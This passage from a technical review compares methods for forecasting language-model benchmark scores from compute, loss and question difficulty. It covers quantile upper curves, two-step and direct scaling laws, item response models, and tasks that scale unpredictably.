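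### Measurement error in the skills

The beta distribution gives each benchmark its own amount of scatter. Kearns makes a similar change to the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, which use principal components as capabilities. Kearns objects that those components treat all variation in the scores as real differences in capability, and that the largest one mostly reflects model size.

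The first fault matters because benchmark scores are very noisy. In Kearns's data, a BBH subtask about a table of penguins has only 146 questions, so the random choice of questions alone moves a score near 50% by about 4 points. The wording of the prompt or the required answer format can also raise or lower the score on one subtask in ways that don't help predict scores on the others.

Suppose two subtasks respond equally to a skill with a variance of 1, but their error variances are 0.25 and 1. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest spread, so it gives the noisier subtask 1.4 times the weight of the other. A model given the error variances instead gives the cleaner subtask four times the weight of the noisier one. With enough subtasks, the model can estimate those variances from how closely the scores move together.

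The evidence for the second fault is more mixed. Kearns cites a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, in which the most important factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. In a study of 591 leaderboard models by Ilić and Gignac, one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, but model size explained only 25% of the variation in that factor.

The structured capabilities model in Kearns's thesis deals with both faults. For a model with n parameters, it sets

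capabilities = w log n + ε

corrected logit of the scores = L · capabilities + e.

The vector w describes how each capability grows with size, and ε is the part of a model's capabilities that size doesn't explain. The matrix L contains the loadings, and e is the error specific to each subtask. Principal component analysis is roughly the case where e is zero and size plays no part in estimating the capabilities.

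Kearns first converts the scores to corrected logits because lavaan, the R package used to fit such models, can't fit an S-curve directly. Scores at or below the guessing rate need separate treatment, which matters in practice because 8 of the 19 subtasks have only two answer options.

The data cover 4,395 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. To compare the two approaches, Kearns estimated capabilities from some of the BBH subtasks and used them to predict scores on a held-out subtask. The structured capabilities model predicted these scores more accurately than the observational scaling law did. Including model size also removed the dominant factor that appeared in an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores.

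This supports the case for modelling measurement error but is a fairly mild test of generalisation. Kearns describes the held-out subtasks as out-of-distribution, yet they come from the same collection as the subtasks used for fitting, and all of them were run on the same leaderboard. Performance on a new benchmark with a different format would be harder to predict.

The test also uses each model's scores on other subtasks, so it doesn't show how well the method would forecast the scores of a model that hasn't been trained yet. For such a model, ε is unknown, so the forecast would depend only on w log n. It would be the same for every model with the same number of parameters, whatever its family or training data, a weakness the method would share with the pooled law.

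Both new methods work with average scores, and Cai and colleagues leave the modelling of individual questions to future work. *Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, models individual questions by separating a model's ability from the characteristics of each question. Its main aim is to reduce the amount of evaluation needed to fit scaling laws, which can otherwise involve thousands of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

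## A curve for the best models at each level of compute

The laws so far all predict a typical score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) instead fits a curve so that about 98% of the models with a given amount of compute score below it. Like the pooled law, it uses one sigmoid for all families.

This matters because developers rarely use a model without first post-training it, for example to follow instructions, and the results vary greatly. The leaderboard data include 633 models built on Llama 3 8B, all with the same pretraining compute. An average over such a group includes many weak attempts, whereas a developer choosing a compute budget wants to know what score a well-made model could reach.

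The paper describes this as the performance a developer can expect "with high probability", which is misleading because the curve is closer to a target than a forecast. By definition, a model picked at random from those with the same compute has only a 2% chance of beating the curve, and even the best of 34 random picks has only about a 50% chance. A developer with a good recipe has better odds.

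### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

A quantile is the value that a given share of the data falls below. The median is the 0.5 quantile, and this curve estimates the 0.98 quantile. Least squares finds a mean, while quantile regression finds a quantile by minimising the pinball loss. For quantile τ, a model that scores r points above the curve adds τ·r to the loss, and one that scores r points below adds (1 − τ)·r.

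Suppose five models with the same compute score 30%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 70%, and we want the 0.75 quantile. A model above the curve then adds three times as much to the loss as one the same distance below.

| Height of the curve | Loss from models above | Loss from models below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (median) | 22.5 | 5.0 | 27.5 |
| 47% (mean) | 19.5 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 8.75 | 23.75 |
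| 60% | 7.5 | 18.75 | 26.25 |
| 70% (highest score) | 0 | 28.75 | 28.75 |

The best height is 50%. If the top model had scored 90% instead of 70%, the mean would have risen to 51%, but the best height would still be 50%.

At τ = 0.98, a model above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up towards the best scores. To make the fit numerically stable, the researchers also smooth the corner of the loss at r = 0, where r is a model's score minus the curve's value. With scores between 0 and 1, the smoothed loss is ln(1 + e^(50r))/50 − 0.02r.

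The researchers didn't fit the curve to the highest score at each level of compute, which a single odd model can set. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, got 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models with the same base got 36% and 8%. Leaked questions or overfitting to the tests could explain this, though the researchers didn't investigate. The highest score also tends to rise as more people fine-tune the same base model, even if their methods don't improve.

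A high quantile reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. In a group of fewer than 50 models, the 0.98 quantile is the highest score. The fit then relies on the sigmoid's smooth shape to limit the effect of an outlier, since that shape ties the curve's value at each level of compute to its values at nearby levels.

### The curve and its data

For each benchmark, the researchers fit the earlier formula with an adjustable floor and ceiling, y₀ + L · σ(a + βz), where z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute. A fine-tuned model therefore has the same z as its base model, however much compute its post-training used.

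The main data come from the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. After the leaderboard closed in March 2025, the researchers ran the same tests on about 2,400 open models that it had not covered, including newer families such as Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3.

A fit to all periods of the leaderboard at once gives these upper scores for 10²⁴ FLOPs of pretraining:

| Benchmark | Estimated 0.98 quantile |
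|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% |
| BBH | 70.0% |
| MMLU-PRO | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% |
| MuSR | 53.5% |
| GPQA | 42.4% |

These figures describe the models people had submitted, not a physical limit. If a better recipe was rare among those models, the same compute could produce higher scores.

### A sigmoid against a spline

The researchers tested the sigmoid against three alternatives. The first was a constant that doesn't depend on compute, and the second was a set of flat steps, one for each band of compute. The third was a spline that replaces the straight line a + βz inside the sigmoid with a flexible curve that never decreases.

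They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next, which gave three tests per benchmark. Besides the pinball loss, they measured the coverage error, which is the difference between 98% and the share of models in a band of compute that score at or below the curve. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and three tests.

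| Curve | Pinball loss, fitted period | Pinball loss, next period | Coverage error, fitted period (points) | Coverage error, next period (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Steps | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The pinball losses can't fall to zero, because most models score well below the best. A model 20 points below the curve has a loss of 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, about the same as the averages in the table. Comparing each curve with the constant is more informative. In the fitted period, the spline's loss is 25% lower than the constant's, and the sigmoid's is 24% lower. In the next period, both are 21% lower.

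The more flexible spline fit the old models slightly better but had almost no advantage on new ones. If the true curve had a lasting bend that a sigmoid can't fit, the spline should have kept its advantage on the new models. The sigmoid is a reasonable default because it is simpler and had a slightly lower coverage error on later models.

This is weaker evidence that the curve is S-shaped. The steps did nearly as well, although they assume only that the curve is flat within each band. Many other smooth, rising curves would probably do as well.

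The researchers also limited each test to levels of compute that both periods covered. They were predicting later models within the same range of compute, so the near-tie doesn't show that a sigmoid fitted to small models would extrapolate well to larger ones. Even within that range, a coverage error of 2.2 points is large when only 2% of models should be above the curve.

### Choosing which models to test

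Fitting the curve requires scores from many models, and testing them all takes a lot of compute. The researchers therefore looked for a smaller set of models that would determine the curve almost as well, assuming that the compute needed to test a model is proportional to its number of parameters.

1. Start with models at both ends of the compute range and near the curve's midpoint, and fit a rough sigmoid.
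2. For each remaining model, calculate how much its score would reduce the uncertainty of the curve, averaged over all bands of compute. Add a bonus for bands with few chosen models.
3. Divide the result by the cost of testing the model, and add the model with the highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The calculation doesn't use the scores of the models under consideration. About 20% of the full testing budget was enough to get close to the curve fitted to all the data, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR. Scores on those two benchmarks vary relatively little, so their curves are easier to estimate.

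### Which curves stayed in place

The curves for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-PRO and MuSR were stable from one period to the next. On MATH Level 5, too many of the newer models beat the older curve. IFEval had the same problem to a lesser extent, mainly in the earliest test. The largest errors were in a few bands of medium to high compute.

The leaderboard's curves also stayed above nearly all of the best scores from the newly tested models. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the improvement was mostly among models trained with high compute.

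Post-training probably explains much of this drift. MATH Level 5 and IFEval are also the benchmarks where post-training helps most. Base models score far below the upper curve on both, but fairly close to it on MMLU-PRO. Better post-training can therefore raise maths scores considerably without more pretraining compute.

A second fit uses model size and release date instead of compute, and shows how fast maths scores have improved. It estimates the 0.98 quantile of scores for a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period the data cover, with the newly tested models included in the data.

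| Benchmark | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-PRO | 15% | 52% |

Chance in the choice of questions can't explain such a rise in maths scores. According to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, the benchmark has 1,324 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The rise on MMLU-PRO among models of a given size is consistent with its stable curve, because the curve relates scores to compute rather than size. Newer models of a given size are often trained on far more data, which takes more compute. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model, for instance, took about 20 times as much compute as Llama 2's 7-billion one.

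Maths scores depend on a model's date as well as its compute. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, close to the level at which the combined leaderboard fit gives 53.9%. The latest estimate for a model of that size is 94%. The two fits use different inputs and data, but the gap suggests that the combined curve is badly out of date for maths and unsuitable for planning a new model.

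On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, which used older benchmarks, top scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose sharply between the first two periods, but scores on all six benchmarks had stopped improving by the third. By then, only MMLU scores still rose clearly with compute. The researchers suspect that the other tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

### Checking for leaked questions

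Leaked questions could also push up maths scores on newer tests. To check for this, the researchers used AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American maths competition, and MATH-500, an older set of 500 problems. Their test relies on a useful property of sigmoids. If the logits of two benchmark scores both rise in a straight line with log compute,

logit(A) = a₁ + b₁z and logit(M) = a₂ + b₂z,

then solving the second equation for z and substituting it into the first gives

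logit(A) = (a₁ − a₂b₁/b₂) + (b₁/b₂) · logit(M).

A model's MATH-500 score therefore predicts its AIME score without any compute figures. If AIME questions had leaked, models released after the competition in February 2025 should score higher on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

Across 90 models, the later ones scored higher than predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers conclude there is no clear evidence of leakage, though they can't rule out a modest effect. The test also wouldn't detect a leak that raised both scores, so it doesn't show how much of the drift on MATH Level 5 is real progress. But better training in mathematical reasoning after February 2025 could raise AIME scores without any leak.

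### Frontier models

The researchers also fitted upper curves to public scores for frontier models, including closed ones with known compute. These data cover fewer models than the leaderboard. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME showed no pattern of improvement. The sigmoid again performed about as well as the spline. On MMLU, its loss was 0.0042 and the spline's was 0.0043, and on MMLU-PRO both had a loss of 0.0045.

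Given the maths results, a developer couldn't use this curve to predict a frontier model's maths score, even if a sigmoid works well for GPQA Diamond. Compute may still help with maths, because the curve uses pretraining compute, which leaves out the post-training that helped open models so much.

Pretraining compute also doesn't include the tokens a model generates while working on its answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that, on GPQA Diamond, a model with a tenth of the training compute can match a larger model's score by using 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. A model's position relative to the upper curve therefore depends partly on how many tokens the testers allow.

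## Predicting loss first, then accuracy

Most of the laws so far predict a benchmark score directly from training compute, or from model size and training tokens. A two-step law first predicts the model's loss on the benchmark and then converts that loss into an accuracy.

The loss here is the task loss. Like pretraining loss, it is an average of −ln(p), but p is the probability that the model gives to the text of a question's correct answer. Researchers usually adjust this loss for the length of the answer.

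Task loss can improve before accuracy does. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often count a question as correct if the model gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a small model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 2%, while a wrong answer stays at 3%. The model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on that question has fallen by 0.69. Researchers can therefore fit a loss curve using smaller, cheaper models, including ones that score no better than guessing.

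### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step law that Meta used to forecast how its largest model, Llama 3 405B, would score on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Meta trained small models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs each. It then took the model with the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted a linear relationship between these models' task loss and compute.

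Meta then fitted a sigmoid to predict accuracy from task loss. For this step it added the older Llama 2 models, which were trained with much more compute than the small ones. The forecast was only slightly below the actual score of Llama 3 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models.

This is an impressive distance, but only the loss fit had to extrapolate across all of it. By the usual estimate, Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, so the accuracy fit included a model within a factor of 45 of the target's compute. Including Llama 2 also requires assuming that two models with the same task loss get the same accuracy, even if their training data and tokenizers differ. The paper shows the forecast for only one benchmark, so it provides little evidence of how often the method works this well.

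Meta's version also takes compute as its only input, which is reasonable for models close to the best size for their compute budget. Developers often train a smaller model on many more tokens because it is cheaper to run. A forecast for such a model needs size and tokens as separate inputs.

### The model ladder

Bhagia and colleagues published a version with separate inputs in December 2024. They trained a model ladder, a series of small models that share a recipe and increase in scale. The ladder had 16 runs, with four model sizes (190, 370 and 760 million parameters, and 1.3 billion) each trained at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter.

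For a model with s parameters and t training tokens, the first step predicts the task loss:

L = A/s^α + B/t^β + E.

Here α and β are exponents, not an intercept and slope. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it sees more data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second step converts the loss into an accuracy:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

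The floor is b, the height of the curve above the floor is a, and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint. Accuracy falls as loss rises, so k must be negative if a is positive. Fitting software may instead return a positive k and a negative a, which can describe exactly the same curve, but b is then the ceiling. Anyone comparing published values of k should therefore check the sign of a.

The next table uses invented constants for a four-option test. The constants for the loss are A = 0.25, B = 0.9, α = β = 0.3 and E = 0.4, with s and t in billions. Those for the accuracy are a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −6 and L₀ = 0.8.

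| Parameters | Training tokens | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 1.41 | 27% |
| 1.3 billion | 260 billion | 0.80 | 62% |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 0.61 | 81% |
| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 0.59 | 84% |

The loss can't fall below 0.4 in this example, so the accuracy can't rise above 94%, even though a + b is 100%. A two-step law can have a realistic ceiling even if none of the models used to fit it score near the top, provided the loss fit estimates E well.

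The two steps also use different amounts of data. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A mid-run checkpoint therefore has a higher loss than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens, so only the 16 finished models are suitable for fitting the first formula. The second formula needs only pairs of loss and accuracy, so the researchers could fit it to about 1,400 checkpoints from throughout the 16 runs. These checkpoints aren't all independent observations, because neighbouring ones from the same run are very similar.

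The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion, the sizes in the last two rows of the table. If compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, the whole ladder took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 1% of the compute for the two targets. The targets used roughly 80 and 190 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. They were trained on about 570 and 385 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 200 for the ladder models.

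Bhagia and colleagues forecast accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On four of them, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. The average error over all eight was therefore at most about 4.5 points, which is good for such a long extrapolation, but a developer would need to know in advance whether a benchmark was one of the more predictable ones.

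The benchmarks with large errors tended to be those where loss or accuracy changed noticeably from one checkpoint to the next. If a model's score moves by several points over a short stretch of training, even a perfect curve can't predict its exact final score. A developer can measure this variation on the small models before relying on a forecast. Training fewer ladder models to save money is risky, because the forecasts tended to get worse with fewer of them.

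The method also works better on some tests than others. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which loss to use when a model has to write a program or a free-form answer, since there may be many correct ones. On some tasks, loss predicts accuracy poorly.

### How an error in the loss changes the forecast

For small errors, the error of a two-step forecast is approximately the error of the accuracy curve plus the slope of that curve times the error in the loss. In the invented example, overestimating the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.03 would lower its predicted accuracy by 2.6 points. The same mistake for the smallest model would lower its predicted accuracy by only 0.3 points, because the curve is almost flat there.

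If the accuracy curve is also 2 points too low at that loss, the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model is 4.6 points too low. If the curve is 2 points too high, the errors mostly cancel and the forecast is only 0.6 points too low. Adding a step creates another source of error, but it doesn't make every forecast worse.

Part of the error in the accuracy curve is unavoidable, because task loss doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose two models both give the right option a probability of 30%, so their losses on the question are identical. One gives the wrong options 25%, 25% and 20% and answers correctly, while the other gives them 40%, 20% and 10% and answers incorrectly. Averaging over many questions evens out much of this variation, but if larger models distribute the remaining probability differently from small ones, a curve fitted on small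 models will be biased.

### Predicting accuracy directly

A year after the ladder, Krajewski and colleagues argued that the extra step does more harm than good. Their direct law is

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The law has only two parameters for each benchmark, A and α.

Suppose ten times the compute halves −ln Q, which corresponds to an α of about 0.3. Successive tenfold increases in compute then raise a rescaled accuracy of 2% to 14%, 38%, 61%, 78% and 88%. This S-curve is asymmetrical, unlike the sigmoid. It is steepest at 1/e, or about 37% of the way up, while the sigmoid is steepest at 50%.

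The direct law can be seen as a special case of predicting through a loss. If a loss falls as a power law towards zero and the accuracy is e^(−loss), combining the two formulas gives the direct law. The researchers skip the loss and fit the combined formula to the scores.

The 130 experiments used models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the comparison with the two-step law, every method was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used to predict the larger ones. One version of the two-step law used a straight line to get from task loss to accuracy, and the other used the sigmoid. The table also includes the broken neural scaling law, another direct method.

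| Method | Mean absolute error on larger models (points) | R² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law, two parameters | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Broken neural scaling law | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-step law, straight line | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-step law, sigmoid | 4.7 | 0.974 |

The direct law's error was about a third of either two-step version's. These errors appear to be averages over only five multiple-choice benchmarks, because they match the direct methods' separately reported errors on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). Over all twelve benchmarks, the direct law's average error was 2.0 points, as given earlier.

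Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that compound across the two steps. They say the two-step laws often fit the smaller models better but extrapolate worse. That was true on ARC-Challenge, where the two-step sigmoid law fitted better than the broken neural scaling law. But on average, both two-step versions had a lower R² than both direct methods, so part of their disadvantage was already visible in the fitted runs.

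The choice of loss doesn't seem to be the problem. The researchers also tried to predict accuracy from the loss on ordinary web text and from other measures of the probability that models gave to correct answers. Nearly all of these tracked accuracy with an R² above 0.95, as expected for models that share a recipe, because more compute improves all the measures. This doesn't show that web-text loss could predict which of two different recipes would score higher.

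The result is good evidence for the direct law over short extrapolations. The held-out runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, compared with factors of about 80 and 190 for the ladder and 3,800 for Llama 3. The direct law is also harder to use on very small models. Its developers left out runs that scored close to chance, and found that the law extrapolates reliably only once compute passes a threshold that depends on the benchmark. A fairer test of long extrapolations would fit both laws to the same ladder and use them to predict the same distant targets.

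The comparison also used compute as the only input for both kinds of law. A second version of the direct law treats size and tokens separately:

−ln Q = A/s^α + B/t^β.

This law has the same form as the first step of the ladder's law, but without the constant E, since the researchers assume a perfect score is possible. They held out all runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and all runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in their data. The average error was 1.8 points. This suggests that the direct law also works for models trained on unusually many tokens per parameter, though the ladder's targets had much higher ratios.

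The direct law also works on tests without answer options. Its error on HumanEval was 1.7 points, and it doesn't require choosing a loss for computer programs. I would start with the direct law if the small models already score clearly above chance and the target is less than about ten times larger. For larger targets, the two-step law has the better record so far, though only on a few target models. Its sigmoid is also still a common baseline, including for a neural network that predicts accuracy.

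### Separating ability from difficulty

Both kinds of law need new parameters for each benchmark. Truong and colleagues note that the two-step law's sigmoid is sensitive to the starting values and settings of the fit. Their item response scaling law, published in June 2026, replaces the benchmark's curve with a curve for each question.

The law still has two stages. In the first, a model's ability θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

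θ = a log C + b.

The second stage gives the model's chance of answering question j correctly:

P_j = σ(d_j(θ − z_j)).

The difficulty z_j is the ability at which the chance is 50%, and the discrimination d_j is how sharply the chance rises around that point. The predicted benchmark score is the average of P_j over all questions. Each training recipe has its own a and b, while each question has its own d_j and z_j, which are the same for every model.

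Suppose a test has three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and every discrimination is 1. A model with an ability of 0 has a 73%, 50% and 12% chance of answering them correctly, respectively, so its expected score is 45%. If ten times the compute raises its ability to 1, the chances become 88%, 73% and 27%, and the expected score is 63%. Adding a fourth question with a known difficulty would change the forecast but wouldn't require testing the model again.

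The benchmark's curve is an average of these sigmoids, so it is usually flatter than the curve for a single question and doesn't have to be a sigmoid. The formula has no floor for guessing, even though all the pretraining benchmarks in the study are multiple-choice.

Sharing the question parameters also lets researchers test a new model with fewer questions. Once they know the difficulties, they can estimate the model's ability by adaptive testing, as in some computerised exams. After each answer, they update the estimate and choose the most informative question for a model of that ability, since questions that are far too easy or too hard add little information.

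Most item response models record only whether an answer is right or wrong. To get more information from each answer, Truong and colleagues use the probability that the language model gives to the correct option, and they describe the scatter of those probabilities with a beta distribution. In a simulation of the simpler version, where all questions have the same discrimination, two models were enough to estimate the difficulties almost perfectly, compared with at least 64 when answers were scored right or wrong. We should expect a smaller advantage on real data, because the simulated probabilities had very little noise and came from the same formula that was fitted to them.

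### Ranking data mixtures with 50 questions per benchmark

The main experiment used models from DataDecide, a collection for studying the choice of training data. It contains models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. Truong and colleagues had results for 6,612 checkpoints on 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the question parameters from five randomly chosen mixtures. For the other 20, they fitted scaling laws on smaller models and predicted which mixtures would give the best 1-billion-parameter models.

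They used only 50 questions from each benchmark, or 500 in total, which cuts the number of questions by about 98.7%. The paper's figure of 99.9% compares the 50 questions for one benchmark with the full number for all ten.

The researchers measured success by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixtures that a law ranks in the right order. Random guessing gets 50%. A law whose forecasts are all 10 points too low can still get 100%, so this measure doesn't show how accurately a law predicts scores. The baseline was a two-step law with compute as its only input, which the researchers fitted both to accuracy and to the average probability of the correct option.

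| Benchmarks | Item response law compared with the two-step law |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU | About equal to the two-step law fitted to probabilities |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | More reliable rankings |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, Winogrande | No useful trend |

The gains on four benchmarks are useful, especially with so few questions. On the three benchmarks in the first row, both laws did better when fitted to probabilities than to right-or-wrong answers, so developers could get some of the benefit by keeping the two-step law and fitting it to probabilities.

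Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to questions that are too similar in difficulty, so that choosing questions adaptively makes little difference. Difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.19 in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.55 in ARC-Challenge. The researchers also call HellaSwag extremely noisy, but this seems doubtful as a general description, because loss predicted HellaSwag accuracy almost perfectly in the experiments by Krajewski and colleagues. The results may differ because ranking similar data mixtures requires much more precision than following one recipe as it scales up.

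Ability estimates from the easier questions of a benchmark also predicted the scaling curve on the harder ones, without using the models' answers to the harder questions. Estimates from ARC-Easy likewise predicted the curve on ARC-Challenge. This works only if both sets of questions measure the same ability and the difficulties of the harder questions are already known.

That requirement is the law's main limit. The law can't forecast scores on a new benchmark until other models have answered the questions, and difficulties measured under one test format may not apply to another. The models used for calibration also seem to include some with 1 billion parameters, the same size as the targets. A developer planning the largest model so far would have no models of that size to calibrate on, so the experiment doesn't show how well the difficulties would apply at a new scale. The paper presents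 the method as a complement to the traditional laws.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers applied the same formula to repeated attempts at a question, using 12 models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 attempts per question. With 50 attempts per question, the formula predicted the benefit of further attempts more accurately than the usual calculation for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary because it covers so few models.

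### Using a whole solution instead of the final answer

Researchers can also replace task loss with more detailed measures. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's worked solution. One of its measures is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable tokens. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict parts of the solution, so these measures can improve long before accuracy does.

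They also tried this on DataDecide, ranking all 25 data mixtures by average score over the ten benchmarks. Their best measure ranked more than 85% of the pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter targets. Matching that result by ranking the mixtures on the small models' benchmark scores took more than a tenth of the targets' compute.

Patel and colleagues mention the two-step law but don't test it. Their forecasting experiment compares the new measures with two baselines, an exponential curve in the loss on general web text and a sigmoid in the logarithm of training steps. They fitted all three methods to early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, up to step 80,000, and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points for the new measures, 5.9 for web-text loss and 5.5 for the sigmoid.

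The new measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On MMLU their error was 0.1 points and the sigmoid's was 5.8, but on OpenBookQA the sigmoid was almost exactly right and the new measures were off by 6.9 points. The paper also doesn't make clear whether each measure's final value was forecast or taken from the finished model. If it was taken from the finished model, the experiment shows that the measures track accuracy well, but not that a developer at step 80,000 could have predicted the final score. All the checkpoints come from one training run, so the experiment also doesn't test whether the same curves hold from small models to large ones.

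## Tasks that do not follow the curve

The laws so far assume that a benchmark score rises with scale in some regular way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) had tested in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, and judged that scores improved predictably on only 18 (39%).

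*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that studies such as the one by Gadre and colleagues find averages over many tasks more predictable than many individual scores. Averaging cancels much of the noise. If chance moves the score on each of 16 tasks by about 4 points, independently, it moves their average by only about 1 point. A developer can therefore have a good forecast of the average but a poor one for the task that matters most.

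### Five ways to be unpredictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho call a task predictable if accuracy rises without much scatter around the trend. They sorted the other 28 tasks into five patterns. Some of the examples in the table come from other studies.

| Pattern | Accuracy as loss falls | Example | Can a rising sigmoid represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Falls | NeQA (questions with a negation added), among smaller models | No |
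| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA, in the data of Gadre and colleagues | No |
| Noisy | Rises with a lot of scatter | MMLU, though the scatter varies greatly between experiments | The trend, but not the individual scores |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | BoolQ, in the DataDecide models | Only as a flat line |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | Three-digit subtraction, in the data of Ruan and colleagues | Yes, with a steep slope |

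A sigmoid can't change direction, because its gradient is always β times a positive number. Sloth's learned curves and the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues have the same limitation.

A sigmoid with a negative β could fit an inverse task, but it would predict that every larger model does worse. That forecast is risky because the trend can reverse. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger models did worse, but most of the winning tasks turned out to be U-shaped when researchers tested even larger models, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). A sigmoid with its floor fixed at the guessing rate also cannot fit scores below that rate, which can occur when a model falls for trick questions.

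### What the 39% measures

The horizontal axis in this analysis is the loss on a validation corpus, a set of ordinary text kept out of training. In the best case, Lourie, Hu and Cho write, some transformation of the score is a straight line in some transformation of the loss. The curve they fitted comes from Gadre and colleagues:

error = ε − k · e^(−γ · loss).

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, while k and γ set how far and how fast the error falls. Accuracy is 1 minus the error, so it forms a straight line when plotted against e^(−γ · loss).

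This curve gets steeper as the loss falls and never levels off at the top. A task that follows a perfect sigmoid from floor to ceiling therefore counts as a breakthrough, so 39% isn't the share of tasks that a sigmoid fits. That share is probably higher, because a sigmoid can fit the breakthrough tasks and its lower part is almost an exponential anyway. (In principle the logit is also an allowed transformation of the score, and it would turn a sigmoid into a straight line.)

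Which group a task belongs to can depend on the range of models. Suppose accuracy is exactly σ(4 × (3 − loss)), with a floor of zero, and we draw an exponential through the two weakest models.

| Loss | Actual accuracy | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 3.50 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 3.25 | 26.9% | 30.0% |
| 3.00 | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| 2.75 | 73.1% | 189% |

Someone who had tested only the first three models might call this task predictable, but results from more models beyond the last row would make it look like a breakthrough.

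Even if a sigmoid fits a breakthrough task's scores after they have risen, it may have been useless for forecasting the rise. Flat scores barely constrain estimates of where the rise will begin or how steep it will be. Lourie, Hu and Cho similarly describe the sigmoid as difficult to extrapolate.

The 39% is also a rough figure. The researchers sorted the tasks by eye, using informal definitions, so that the result wouldn't depend on one formula. They admit that others might disagree about some of the tasks, or about any formal rule used instead. The figure describes a single collection of models and tests.

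### Changing the validation text

A law based on loss also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web text, and others on RedPajama, another large training corpus. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted these models' scores against their loss on C4, and then on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, the C4 and RedPajama models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code, the C4 models appeared much better, reaching higher scores even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models appeared better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models appeared better when it was measured on code.

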